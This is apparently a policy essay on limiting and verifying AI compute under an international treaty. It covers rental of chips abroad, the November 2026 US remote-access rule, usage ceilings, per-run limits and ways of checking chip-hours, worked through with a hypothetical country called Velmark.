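Until November 2026, US law left this kind of rental largely unregulated. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The bureau confirmed this in 2014.

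Chinese developers have used data centres abroad to train their models. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from China had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data centre there and planned to take the finished model home. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres.

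On 31 May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that tightened the rules on owning advanced chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips even when its subsidiary installs them in another country. The subsidiary could still rent the same chips from somebody else.

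The argument became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc 2026). A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Remote use was legal at the time. If Moonshot did rent chips this way, rental helped a company under chip controls come close to the leading American developers. We can't tell from the accusation how many chips Moonshot used at once.

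A few days later, the bureau's enforcement staff began drawing up two lists, one of countries where black markets moved chips into China and one of countries where Chinese firms used chips remotely. Stanciuc notes that the bureau built its powers around the movement of goods, which left its authority over cloud contracts in doubt. The House had passed a bill to settle the question, but the Senate had not.

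Companies acted before the outcome was known. According to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026), which cites a Reuters report of 12 November, a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity abroad, others had approached data-centre operators about reservations, and smaller laboratories were considering the same. They feared that the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would speed up new restrictions.

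A compute treaty would set off a similar rush, so the transition period needs its own limit. If negotiators exempted existing contracts for the first 90 days, a country that had booked 608,000 chips in time could perform 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, or three years of Velmark's budget, before the rules applied to it.

### What the November 2026 rule counts

On 16 November, four days after the Reuters report, the Commerce Department released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a country, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo,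 including China.

The threshold for "significant volume" is a computing speed, although the words suggest a total. Morrison Foerster gives it as 12 million aggregate TPP, and neither that note nor Wiley's mentions any period over which use would add up. The rule therefore counts the capacity a data centre makes available at one moment, so it limits simultaneous use.

By CSIS's conversion, 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s, which would fill fewer than three racks. Two rentals show what such a threshold does:

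- 750 H100s for a year: 6.6 million chip-hours, below the threshold
- 1,000 H100s for a day: 24,000 chip-hours, above the threshold

The first customer does about 270 times as much computing as the second but needs no licence. However, at 40% efficiency it could perform only about 10^25 FLOP in the year, so a run of 10^26 would take more than ten years. A low enough limit on speed therefore also limits the total computing a customer can do in a year.

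The threshold covers one data centre or several "linked" ones, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as sharing resources and balancing work as a unified whole. A customer with 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres might stay below the threshold at every site while using 7,000 chips. This arrangement would work poorly for training one large model but well for experiments. Morrison Foerster expects operators to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest, and highlights the aggregation method as a subject for public comments. A national ceiling under a treaty would have to apply to the total across all sites, linked or not.

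The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts selling large amounts of computing to Chinese companies after its chips arrive needs a licence for the change of use. Centres that were already doing so had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Officials judge applications case by case. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so courts may eventually rule on them.

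Data centres may run commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these functions don't pose the same threat, but the exemption is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. ByteDance could move its recommendation work abroad and use the chips this frees at home to train models, which is the substitution that Heim and Egan warned about.

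The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which officials consider likely places for diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. For burst rentals, the licence requirement matters as much as the threshold because it gives the US government some control over how many chips the most likely host countries have to rent out.

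### A ceiling on simultaneous use

The most direct remedy for bursts is to limit how many chips a country's users may run at the same time, at home and abroad. The count works like the annual account but covers a single hour. If the ceiling is K chips, a country needs at least B ÷ K hours to use a budget of B chip-hours. The table shows what different ceilings would mean for Velmark.

| Ceiling | Multiple of the cap | Shortest time to spend the budget | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Most FLOP in 30 days |
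|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 365 days | 58 days | 0.5 × 10^26 |
| 75,000 | 1.5 | 243 days | 38 days | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 183 days | 29 days | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| None | 12 | 30 days | 4.7 days | 6.3 × 10^26 |

A ceiling equal to the cap is the strictest choice and makes a full-year budget redundant, because 50,000 chips can't use more than 438 million chip-hours in a year. But Velmark's companies use 80,000 chips at their October-to-December peak, so they would have to postpone 66 million chip-hours of work, the same amount as under quarterly budgets. With a ceiling of 75,000 chips, they would postpone 11 million chip-hours, and with a ceiling of 100,000 they wouldn't have to postpone any.

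Twice the cap seems a reasonable starting point for a country like Velmark. It leaves room for seasonal demand and makes a run of 10^26 FLOP take a month instead of a working week. A government that considers a month too little warning should choose 1.5 times the cap, even though the lower limit will draw complaints.

Applying the ceiling at every instant would be unnecessarily strict, because demand for AI services fluctuates and a cloud company may briefly run two copies of a job while moving it between machines. Electricity suppliers, which charge large customers for their peak demand, usually average that demand over 15 or 30 minutes. For chips, an hourly average would be enough. Even if Velmark ran 608,000 chips for half an hour and none for the other half, it would gain nothing useful for training.

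Sharing the ceiling among companies is harder. Suppose two Velmark developers each rent 60,000 chips in the same week, and neither knows of the other's plans. Together they break a ceiling of 100,000, even if every other chip in the country's account is idle. An annual budget allows time to correct such a mistake, but a ceiling doesn't, so Velmark would need a national booking system that approved large rentals in advance. The system would reveal companies' plans to officials, and somebody would have to decide who gets the busy months. An auction could settle that, though it would favour the richest developers.

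A ceiling on use doesn't count chips that Velmark has reserved but isn't running, and Velmark could switch these on within minutes. Charging for unused reservations discourages year-long reservations but does little about ones lasting a few weeks. A second, looser ceiling on contracted capacity, perhaps three times the cap, would help, and inspectors could check it from the contracts alone.

The other gap is cooperation between countries. Six countries with Velmark's cap could each contribute 100,000 rented chips to a joint project. None would exceed its national limit, but the project would have 600,000 chips. To prevent this, the treaty would also have to limit the size or speed of a single project.

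### Limits on a single training run

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement limits the size of training runs. A treaty could do the same, with a limit of, say, 10^26 FLOP per run. This would stop the six countries from pooling their chips to train one much larger model. It wouldn't affect ordinary work, since a company answering users' questions or testing small models would never come near the limit.

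A per-run limit does not prevent the burst itself. Velmark could still rent 608,000 chips and train six models of 10^26 FLOP at the same time in 30 days, with each run within the limit.

The limit is also harder to administer than a ceiling, because inspectors have to decide where one run ends and another begins. Developers routinely continue training a finished model. If Velmark trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, pauses for a week and adds another 9 × 10^25, the model has received nearly twice the permitted computation. The treaty would have to count all the computation that went into the weights, including any reinforcement learning, which for Beam took more chip-hours than the main training stage.

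Counting FLOP per run also requires an estimate of arithmetic efficiency, which a budget in rated chip-hours does not. Negotiators could instead set the per-run limit at 69 million rated chip-hours, which gives 10^26 FLOP at 40% efficiency. A developer that reached 60% efficiency would get 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but that error is tolerable because the limit is mainly meant to rule out runs several times larger.

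### Advance notice

The treaty could instead allow bursts but require Velmark to notify the secretariat, perhaps 60 days ahead, of any rental that would take its total use above its cap. Other governments could then ask what the computing was for, send inspectors or ask the host state to refuse the rental.

Requiring advance notice suits the rental market because large blocks of chips have to be booked ahead anyway. The main drawback is the loss of secrecy, since a company that announces a rental of 80,000 chips for November tells its rivals roughly when its next model will appear. Confidential notices to the secretariat would reduce this problem, although a government that suspected a rival would want to see them. A low notification threshold would most hurt small developers that rent whatever is cheap on the day, so the duty should probably apply only to rentals of thousands of chips.

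A notice without any power to object only gives others time to prepare. The November 2026 rule goes further by letting officials refuse a licence. A treaty among equals might take a middle course and require a notice followed by a waiting period, during which other members could demand an explanation. They could not veto the rental, but the host state would hear their objections before it allowed the rental to begin.

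Some similar reporting duties already exist. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring some applicants for chip licences to list remote users who are based in China or seven other places, or who belong to companies from those places. The buyers of the chips must also screen out unauthorised customers. A notice of a burst would also need to state how many chips the users will run and when, which the list doesn't record.

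### Alerts from cloud companies

Heim and Egan favoured a lighter approach in 2023, in which cloud companies would verify the identity of customers above a compute threshold and tell the government about those approaching it. They advised against a general ban on renting to China, arguing that it would drive customers to less regulated countries and deprive the United States of business and information. They also argued that officials could tighten the rules later, because cloud access is quick to cut off. With the November rule, the US government moved towards tighter control, although it still decides licences case by case.

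Suppose cloud companies had to send alerts when a customer reached 50% and 80% of 10^26 FLOP. How much time this leaves depends on the size of the cluster:

| Chips | Length of the run | Time left after the 50% alert | Time left after the 80% alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 60 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 14 days | 6 days |
| 608,000 | 4.7 days | 2.4 days | 23 hours |

Percentage alerts work well for slow runs, because thirty days is enough for officials to investigate and consult other governments. They work badly for bursts, which cause the most concern, because twenty-three hours might be enough to disconnect a customer only if someone had already decided to do so.

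Cloud companies would have to base the alerts on chip-hours, since they don't see how efficiently a customer's software runs. If they assume 40% efficiency, the 80% alert comes at 56 million chip-hours, but a customer that achieves 60% finishes the run at 46 million, before the second alert. Companies can avoid this by assuming that the chips run at their full rated speed. The alerts would then come at 14 and 22 million chip-hours, and a typical developer would trigger both in the first third of its run. There would be more false alarms, but for each one the company would only have to ask the customer a question.

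A customer can also stay below the alert threshold by dividing its work. If it splits a project equally among three cloud companies, each sees only a third of the computing. Heim and Egan call this "structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which companies can find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A cloud company would learn that its near-threshold customer was also using a lot of computing elsewhere. The method works only among companies that take part, and only if they can recognise the same customer when it uses different subsidiaries.

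It would be better to send the first alert when the customer signs the contract than to wait until metered use reaches 50%. A contract for 608,000 chips over 30 days commits the cloud company to supply 438 million chip-hours, more than six times what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs at 40% efficiency. Alerts based on contracts would give weeks or months of warning for reserved capacity. Alerts based on use would still catch customers who rent by the hour and keep extending.

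### Pairing a total with a speed

Some rules and proposals set a total and a speed together. Dividing one by the other gives the shortest time in which a developer could reach the total:

shortest time = total ÷ (speed × efficiency)

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set two reporting thresholds. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners had to report clusters with a rated speed of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster at that threshold would need 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and 29 days at 40% efficiency.

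The order required a separate report for each threshold but did not forbid anyone to go faster. The 11.6 days is only the result of dividing one threshold by the other. The cluster threshold also applied only to machines in a single data centre. Velmark's 608,000 chips have a combined rated speed of 6.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, six times the threshold, but if they were split evenly among seven data centres, each group would fall below it.

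Aguirre's proposal combines a total of 10^27 FLOP with the executive order's speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. A training run that used the whole total would take 116 days at full speed, or 289 days at 40% efficiency. That is ten times as long as under the executive order, but only because the total is ten times larger. A run of 10^26 FLOP would still take 11.6 days at full speed in both cases, and making it take longer would require a lower speed.

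Negotiators could set the speed limit by working backwards from the warning time they want. For a run of 10^26 FLOP to take at least 60 days at 40% efficiency, the limit has to be 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is Heim and Egan's 48,000 H100s. Negotiators who don't know how efficient a developer's software is could guarantee 60 days by assuming full efficiency, which no developer achieves, but the limit would then have to be 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 19,000 H100s.

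For a national budget, the uncertainty disappears if both limits use rated speed. Velmark's 438 million chip-hours divided by a ceiling of 100,000 chips gives 4,380 hours, or 183 days, whether its developers achieve 20% efficiency or 60%. Better software would let them do more training in that time without using up the budget any sooner.

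## Checking how many hours were used

A budget in chip-hours is harder to check than a cap on chips. Chips last for years, so inspectors who miscount Velmark's chips in June can count them again in December. But use leaves almost no trace on the hardware, so somebody has to record the hours as they happen, and nobody can fill a gap later by examining the chips. If Velmark's records failed for a single day, up to 1.2 million chip-hours could go uncounted.

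The tools for checking use are also less mature. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods the paper reviews need years of research first. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't verify rules about data-centre computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

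Some parts of Velmark's account, U = D + R − F, are easier to check than others. The hours run at home (D) can't exceed the number of installed chips times the hours in the year, so a chip count limits them to 438 million. The hours rented abroad (R) have no such limit. The hours rented out to foreigners (F) reduce Velmark's total, so Velmark has a reason to overstate them. The best check on both R and F is to compare how each rental appears in the two states' accounts. If Velmark claims to have rented out 10 million chip-hours to another state, that state's account should include them under R, and that state has a reason to object if the figure is too high. This check fails if the two states collude or if one of them is outside the treaty.

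### Bills from cloud companies

The provider's bill is the natural starting point for checking the hours used on rented chips. The provider wants to be paid for every hour, so it has a reason not to undercount, and the bill lists the customer, the type of chip and the time. If the budget is in rated chip-hours, these figures need little conversion.

As Heim and Egan noted, a bill gives only the maximum FLOP that the customer could have performed. A bill for 100 million chip-hours corresponds to at most 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but the customer would have performed 1.4 × 10^26 at 40% efficiency and only 6.5 × 10^25 at the 18% that Beam averaged. The maximum doubles if the customer computed in 8 bits instead of 16.

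Several providers may each bill for part of the same project. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist examine how cloud companies could detect workloads that developers have split or modified to avoid regulation. Splitting is a bigger problem for alerts about individual customers than for a national budget, because the country's total includes all the pieces. Every provider still has to report, and somebody has to trace each customer to its home country.

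The largest gap is that a company doesn't receive a bill for using its own chips, so most of Velmark's hours at home may need another kind of record.

### Job logs

The software that assigns jobs to chips already records when each job starts and ends. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies also record each research job's owner, code and datasets, with links to any other jobs it started. For a model answering users, companies would record the model and the tokens it processed.

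The log for a national budget needs to record little more than the chips, hours, location and user's home state. Companies would object less to sharing these than to revealing their code. But a fuller log that includes the code is much easier to check, because inspectors can rerun some of the declared jobs and see whether they produce the same results in about the same time. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". The Washington think tank IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research on verification, so much of this infrastructure does not exist yet.

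Running a job again can confirm that the entry is genuine, but it can't reveal a job that the operator left out of the log. For that, inspectors have to compare the log with the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart call the general approach "compute accounting": a data centre accounts for its chips' hours and shows that too few remain unexplained for a violation. Velmark's account for its home chips might look like this:

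| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 50,000 chips × 8,760 hours | 438 |
| Running, according to the job logs | 350 |
| Idle, according to the operators | 62 |
| Unexplained | 26 |

The treaty should count the unexplained hours as used, because otherwise Velmark could save part of its budget by losing records. Under that rule, an operator gains nothing by deleting a job from the log unless it also claims the chips were idle, so false idle claims are the main thing to check.

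### Power and network measurements

Electricity meters can help because inspectors can own them and keep them outside the operator's control. A working chip usually draws far more power than an idle one. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle A100 drawing between 63 and 96 watts, against a rated maximum of 400. A meter should therefore expose a large group of chips that the operator reports as idle but runs hard all day. Light work would be harder to notice.

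Power readings are much worse at measuring how many operations a chip performed, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work could be hidden within this uncertainty. They took the most energy the declared work could account for, subtracted the least it might have needed, and divided the difference by the least energy a hidden operation could take. They also capped the result at what the chip could do in its remaining time.

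The table gives the results as a share of the computing the chip could do at its published peak speed. Each row adds to what the inspectors know or assume in the row above. The last column applies these shares to Velmark's 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year at rated speed. This column is only an illustration, since the study measured individual chips and didn't extend the calculation to a whole data centre.

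| What the inspectors know or assume | Hidden work they can't rule out | Velmark, operations per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Energy the declared work needs, from running it again at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| Hidden work resembles the language-model layers that the researchers tested | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
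| The chip was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 | 9.3 × 10^25 |

The first figure exceeds 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. It is a theoretical worst case, but in a test on a real chip, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of its capacity. The lower figures are optimistic because no method for checking the clock speed is ready for use.

This is a strong argument for a budget in rated chip-hours. If the treaty counts a chip at its full rating whenever a job holds it, extra work on that chip doesn't change the total, and inspectors only need to know whether the chip was in use. Counting the operations performed would leave them with all the uncertainty in the table.

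Meters can also help identify the kind of work being done. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the repeating rhythm of training steps in a facility's power use. In simulations, the method found at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise often worked for five minutes, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

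*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different approach on a real chip. Kimpson recorded the chip's electric current during permitted work and set a monitor to flag any current that looked different. In the main test, the monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds. If the recording of permitted work is poor, however, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault.

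The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, inspectors watching each of Velmark's 50,000 chips separately would get about 5,700 false alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that a chip did undeclared work, not how much. Both methods would be more useful for enforcing a limit on training runs than for adding up a year's hours.

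Network measurements have a similar role. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Heavy traffic between groups of chips therefore suggests training, but it doesn't show how many operations the chips performed. Scher and Thiergart would also restrict the connections physically. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, so they could serve users but not contribute efficiently to a large training run. This would limit how the chips can be used, but it wouldn't count their hours.

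### Dean and Larsen's disclosures and audits

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen combined several of these records into a procedure for AI companies, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures:

1. The company logs every workload in GPU-hours.
2. It converts the hours of different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. It uses AI systems and staff to separate work that makes AI more capable from other work.
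4. It estimates how much of its computing was idle.
5. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error.
6. An independent auditor checks the disclosure, which also lists any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

A national budget doesn't need the third step, because it counts every hour whatever its purpose, and this removes one of the hardest judgements. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

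The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 of its other projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An auditor of a national account could sample logged chip-hours in the same way. If 6% of the logged chip-hours were false and the auditor could recognise a false entry, the chance of finding at least one in 30 draws would be 1 − 0.94^30, or 84%. But sampling the log would not detect jobs that were never recorded in it.

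Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the results where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, then move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect this to make executives check their own figures more carefully, but they still list deception by executives and conspiracies unknown to the leadership as risks. They are also concerned about outside computing and misclassified work, which could distort a disclosure even if nobody intended to lie.

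They don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. They published quickly and have little confidence in any particular detail, so the 6% is best treated as a target for a good system.

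### What a 6% error means for Velmark

Six percent of Velmark's 438 million chip-hours is about 26 million:

- 438 million × 6% = 26.3 million chip-hours
- 26.3 million × 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP × 40% = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That many chip-hours would keep 3,000 chips running all year, or 18,000 for 60 days. It is less than half of what a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs, but three and a half times what Beam's main training stage used. With this error, inspectors could still detect a country that doubled its use, but they couldn't rule out a hidden project the size of Beam.

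Random metering errors partly cancel out over several years, but deliberate under-reporting accumulates. If Velmark hid 6% of its budget every year, it would have hidden 105 million chip-hours after four years, enough for one and a half runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Negotiators could allow for this by setting the limit on reported use at 412 million chip-hours. Even if Velmark hid another 26 million, its true use would stay within 438 million. But an honest country would lose 6% of its budget because others might cheat.

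If the treaty counts operations performed, this error compounds any error in the efficiency estimate. If Velmark's hours and efficiency were 6% and 30% higher than it reported, it would perform 38% more FLOP than it reported.

The 6% may not apply to a country. Dean and Larsen estimated it for companies, whose disclosures include the difficult classification step that a budget can skip. But a national account has to combine figures from many companies and foreign providers, some of which the auditor can't reach. The estimate also doesn't cover a data centre that Velmark's treaty partners don't know about.

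### Why a budget still needs a count of chips

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research, including rules that don't mention computing, needs both verified records of use and an inventory of chips. If a government required approval before a large training run, a company could break the rule on chips that nobody monitors, so inspectors would have to check that the monitored chips are doing what the company claims and that the company has no other chips. Similarly, if a rule made a company wait before using a new model internally, inspectors would have to know that the model wasn't running anywhere in the company.

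The argument is convincing for rules about how developers use chips, though it comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published Dean and Larsen's proposal. Lifland makes an exception for extreme measures such as switching the chips off. A cap on installed chips is another exception, because inspectors can enforce it with the inventory alone. This is the cap's main practical advantage over a budget, although the cap doesn't limit rented computing.

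*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips an inventory might miss. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Chips with unknown owners could be at hidden sites, though an unknown owner doesn't mean that anyone is hiding them.

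Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because of their large cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could actively conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may do better.

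For Velmark, even the smaller hidden site would matter more than the error in its records:

| Source of unrecorded use | Million chip-hours a year | Share of Velmark's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 6% error in the records | 26 | 6% |
| Hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | 88 | 20% |
| Hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents | 876 | 200% |

At 40% efficiency, the smaller site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, and better job logs at Velmark's declared data centres wouldn't reveal it.

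Utilities may be able to find small sites by monitoring the electricity grid. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with cooling continuously draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. He finds that utilities could almost always identify such a site if it had its own meter. There is a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering parts of the grid with the power recorded by customers' meters there.

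Parshall's results suggest that Koopmanschap and Barten are too pessimistic about a government's ability to search its own territory. A site that shares a meter with a large factory would still be hard to find. In many of the cases he considers, the United States would need roughly 30,000 physical inspections a year, about as many as its workplace-safety agency carries out. His analysis also leaves out sites that generate their own power. More importantly, the method depends on utility data. It could help Velmark's government find a company evading the treaty, but it would be of little use to other countries if the government itself controlled the data and was hiding the chips.

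For that reason, tracking chips from the factory is probably better than searching for them later. Scher and Thiergart also prefer this approach, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the equipment needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each new chip to a registered data centre and concentrate their searches on chips sold before the treaty began. Until they have a reasonably complete count of chips, a low figure for Velmark's use could mean either that it ran few jobs or that it ran jobs on chips missing from the inventory.

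## Effects on large training runs and AI research

A chip-hour counts the same whatever Velmark uses it for, but most governments that want to limit computing worry about particular uses, above all training very capable models. A cap on installed chips doesn't limit running time, so the largest model a capped country can train on its own chips depends on how long its developers keep a single run going.

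### The largest run under each limit

If Velmark uses all 50,000 of its chips for one run of 90 days, it gets

50,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 40% × 7.8 million seconds = 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Under an annual budget, Velmark could use all 438 million chip-hours to train one model and reach 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, four times as much. The table gives the largest run in units of 10^26 FLOP, assuming the run starts and ends within one accounting year.

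| Limit | 60 days | 90 days | 8.6 months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 50,000 chips, none rented abroad | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Annual budget with a ceiling of 100,000 chips | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Annual budget alone | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The first row, which looks strictest, holds only if Velmark rents nothing. The 60-day and 90-day figures in the last row are partly theoretical, because a single run on so many chips would waste some of its computation on oversized batches.

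None of these limits caps the computation used to train a single model. A developer could start a run in January of one year, finish it in December of the next and use both years' budgets, a total of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Only a per-model limit would prevent this, although developers have good reasons not to train for so long.

### How long training runs last

Beam's main training stage took 22 days and its reinforcement learning about four weeks. Larger models usually take longer. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a member of the research organisation Epoch AI said recent large runs took up to 90 days, citing Meta's Llama 3. Epoch AI also found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 leading language models released since 2020. If that trend continued from 90 days in 2024, a run would take about eight months in 2027.

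There is probably a limit to this growth, because a developer that starts later can use better hardware and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the trade-off for a developer that wants the most computation by a deadline T. If it starts at time S, it has T − S left to train. If the computation that a fixed sum buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total is proportional to

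e^(g × S) × (T − S)

which is largest when the run lasts 1/g. With hardware alone improving, they used g = 0.28 per year, so the best run lasts about 3.6 years. Algorithms improve too, and a developer mostly has to choose them at the start. Including them raises g to 0.82 and shortens the best run to 1.2 years. Growing budgets shorten it again, to 6.5 months if the developer can't add chips during the run, or 10.2 months if it can.

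Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with newer growth rates and got 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2. It expected leading developers to reach that length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

Those figures apply to developers who can keep buying more and better chips. Under a cap in H100-equivalents, Velmark's total rated speed stays the same however long it waits, so it gains only better algorithms by waiting. If these improve threefold a year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the best run lasts about 11 months. A run of that length on 50,000 chips uses 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly the whole annual budget. A capped country therefore has more reason than others to train for longer, and 90 days may well understate its largest run.

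The 11-month run uses 3.7 times as many FLOP as a 90-day run that finishes on the same day, but its algorithms are eight months older. If algorithms improve threefold a year, this divides its advantage by 2.1, leaving it only about 1.8 times ahead. Velmark would also have no chips left for experiments or customers for most of a year.

By contrast, a developer renting a small part of the available capacity has a strong incentive to wait, then train briefly on many more chips close to its deadline, as Sevilla and colleagues point out. An annual budget doesn't change that incentive, because the short run and the long one use the same number of chip-hours, but a cap on how many chips a developer can use at once largely removes it.

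### Current models and legal thresholds

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Velmark's 90-day run would be about a third of that size, while its annual budget would cover all of Grok 4's training with a fifth left over. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, four times Velmark's annual budget.

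It isn't clear that the trend has held. Since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, developers have become secretive about the size of their models, and some have turned to other ways of improving them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. One commentator in the LessWrong discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that the notably larger models of late 2025, probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were sized for 10 to 25 times the computation of the original GPT-4. If GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 2 to 5 × 10^26. With a ceiling of 100,000 chips, Velmark could train a model in that range in 90 days.

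The thresholds in law and in proposals are mostly much lower:

| Threshold | FLOP | What happens above it | Time on all Velmark's chips at 40% efficiency | Runs of this size in the annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10^24 | Ban | 14 hours | 630 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties for the developer | 5.8 days | 63 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties | 58 days | 6 |
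| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 | Ban | 19 months | None |

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the thresholds in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who wrote it as MIRI researchers. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. The agreement would ban larger runs, and would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train a finished model further. Models from before the agreement could stay in use. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover models that are well behind the leading ones and cost only about a million dollars each to train.

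MIRI justifies such a low threshold by arguing that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The comparison is a persuasive reason to err on the low side, since a threshold that is too high might allow an irreversible disaster. It gives little help in choosing between 10^24 and 10^25, and MIRI says it isn't attached to its exact figures.

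A national cap would be a poor way to enforce a threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP. For a run of that size to take at least 60 days at 40% efficiency, Velmark could have no more than about 480 chips nationwide. MIRI instead combines its threshold with monitoring of every group of more than 16 H100s. It calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which implies that they run at their full rated speed. At 40% efficiency, they would need about five years.

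### One model or many

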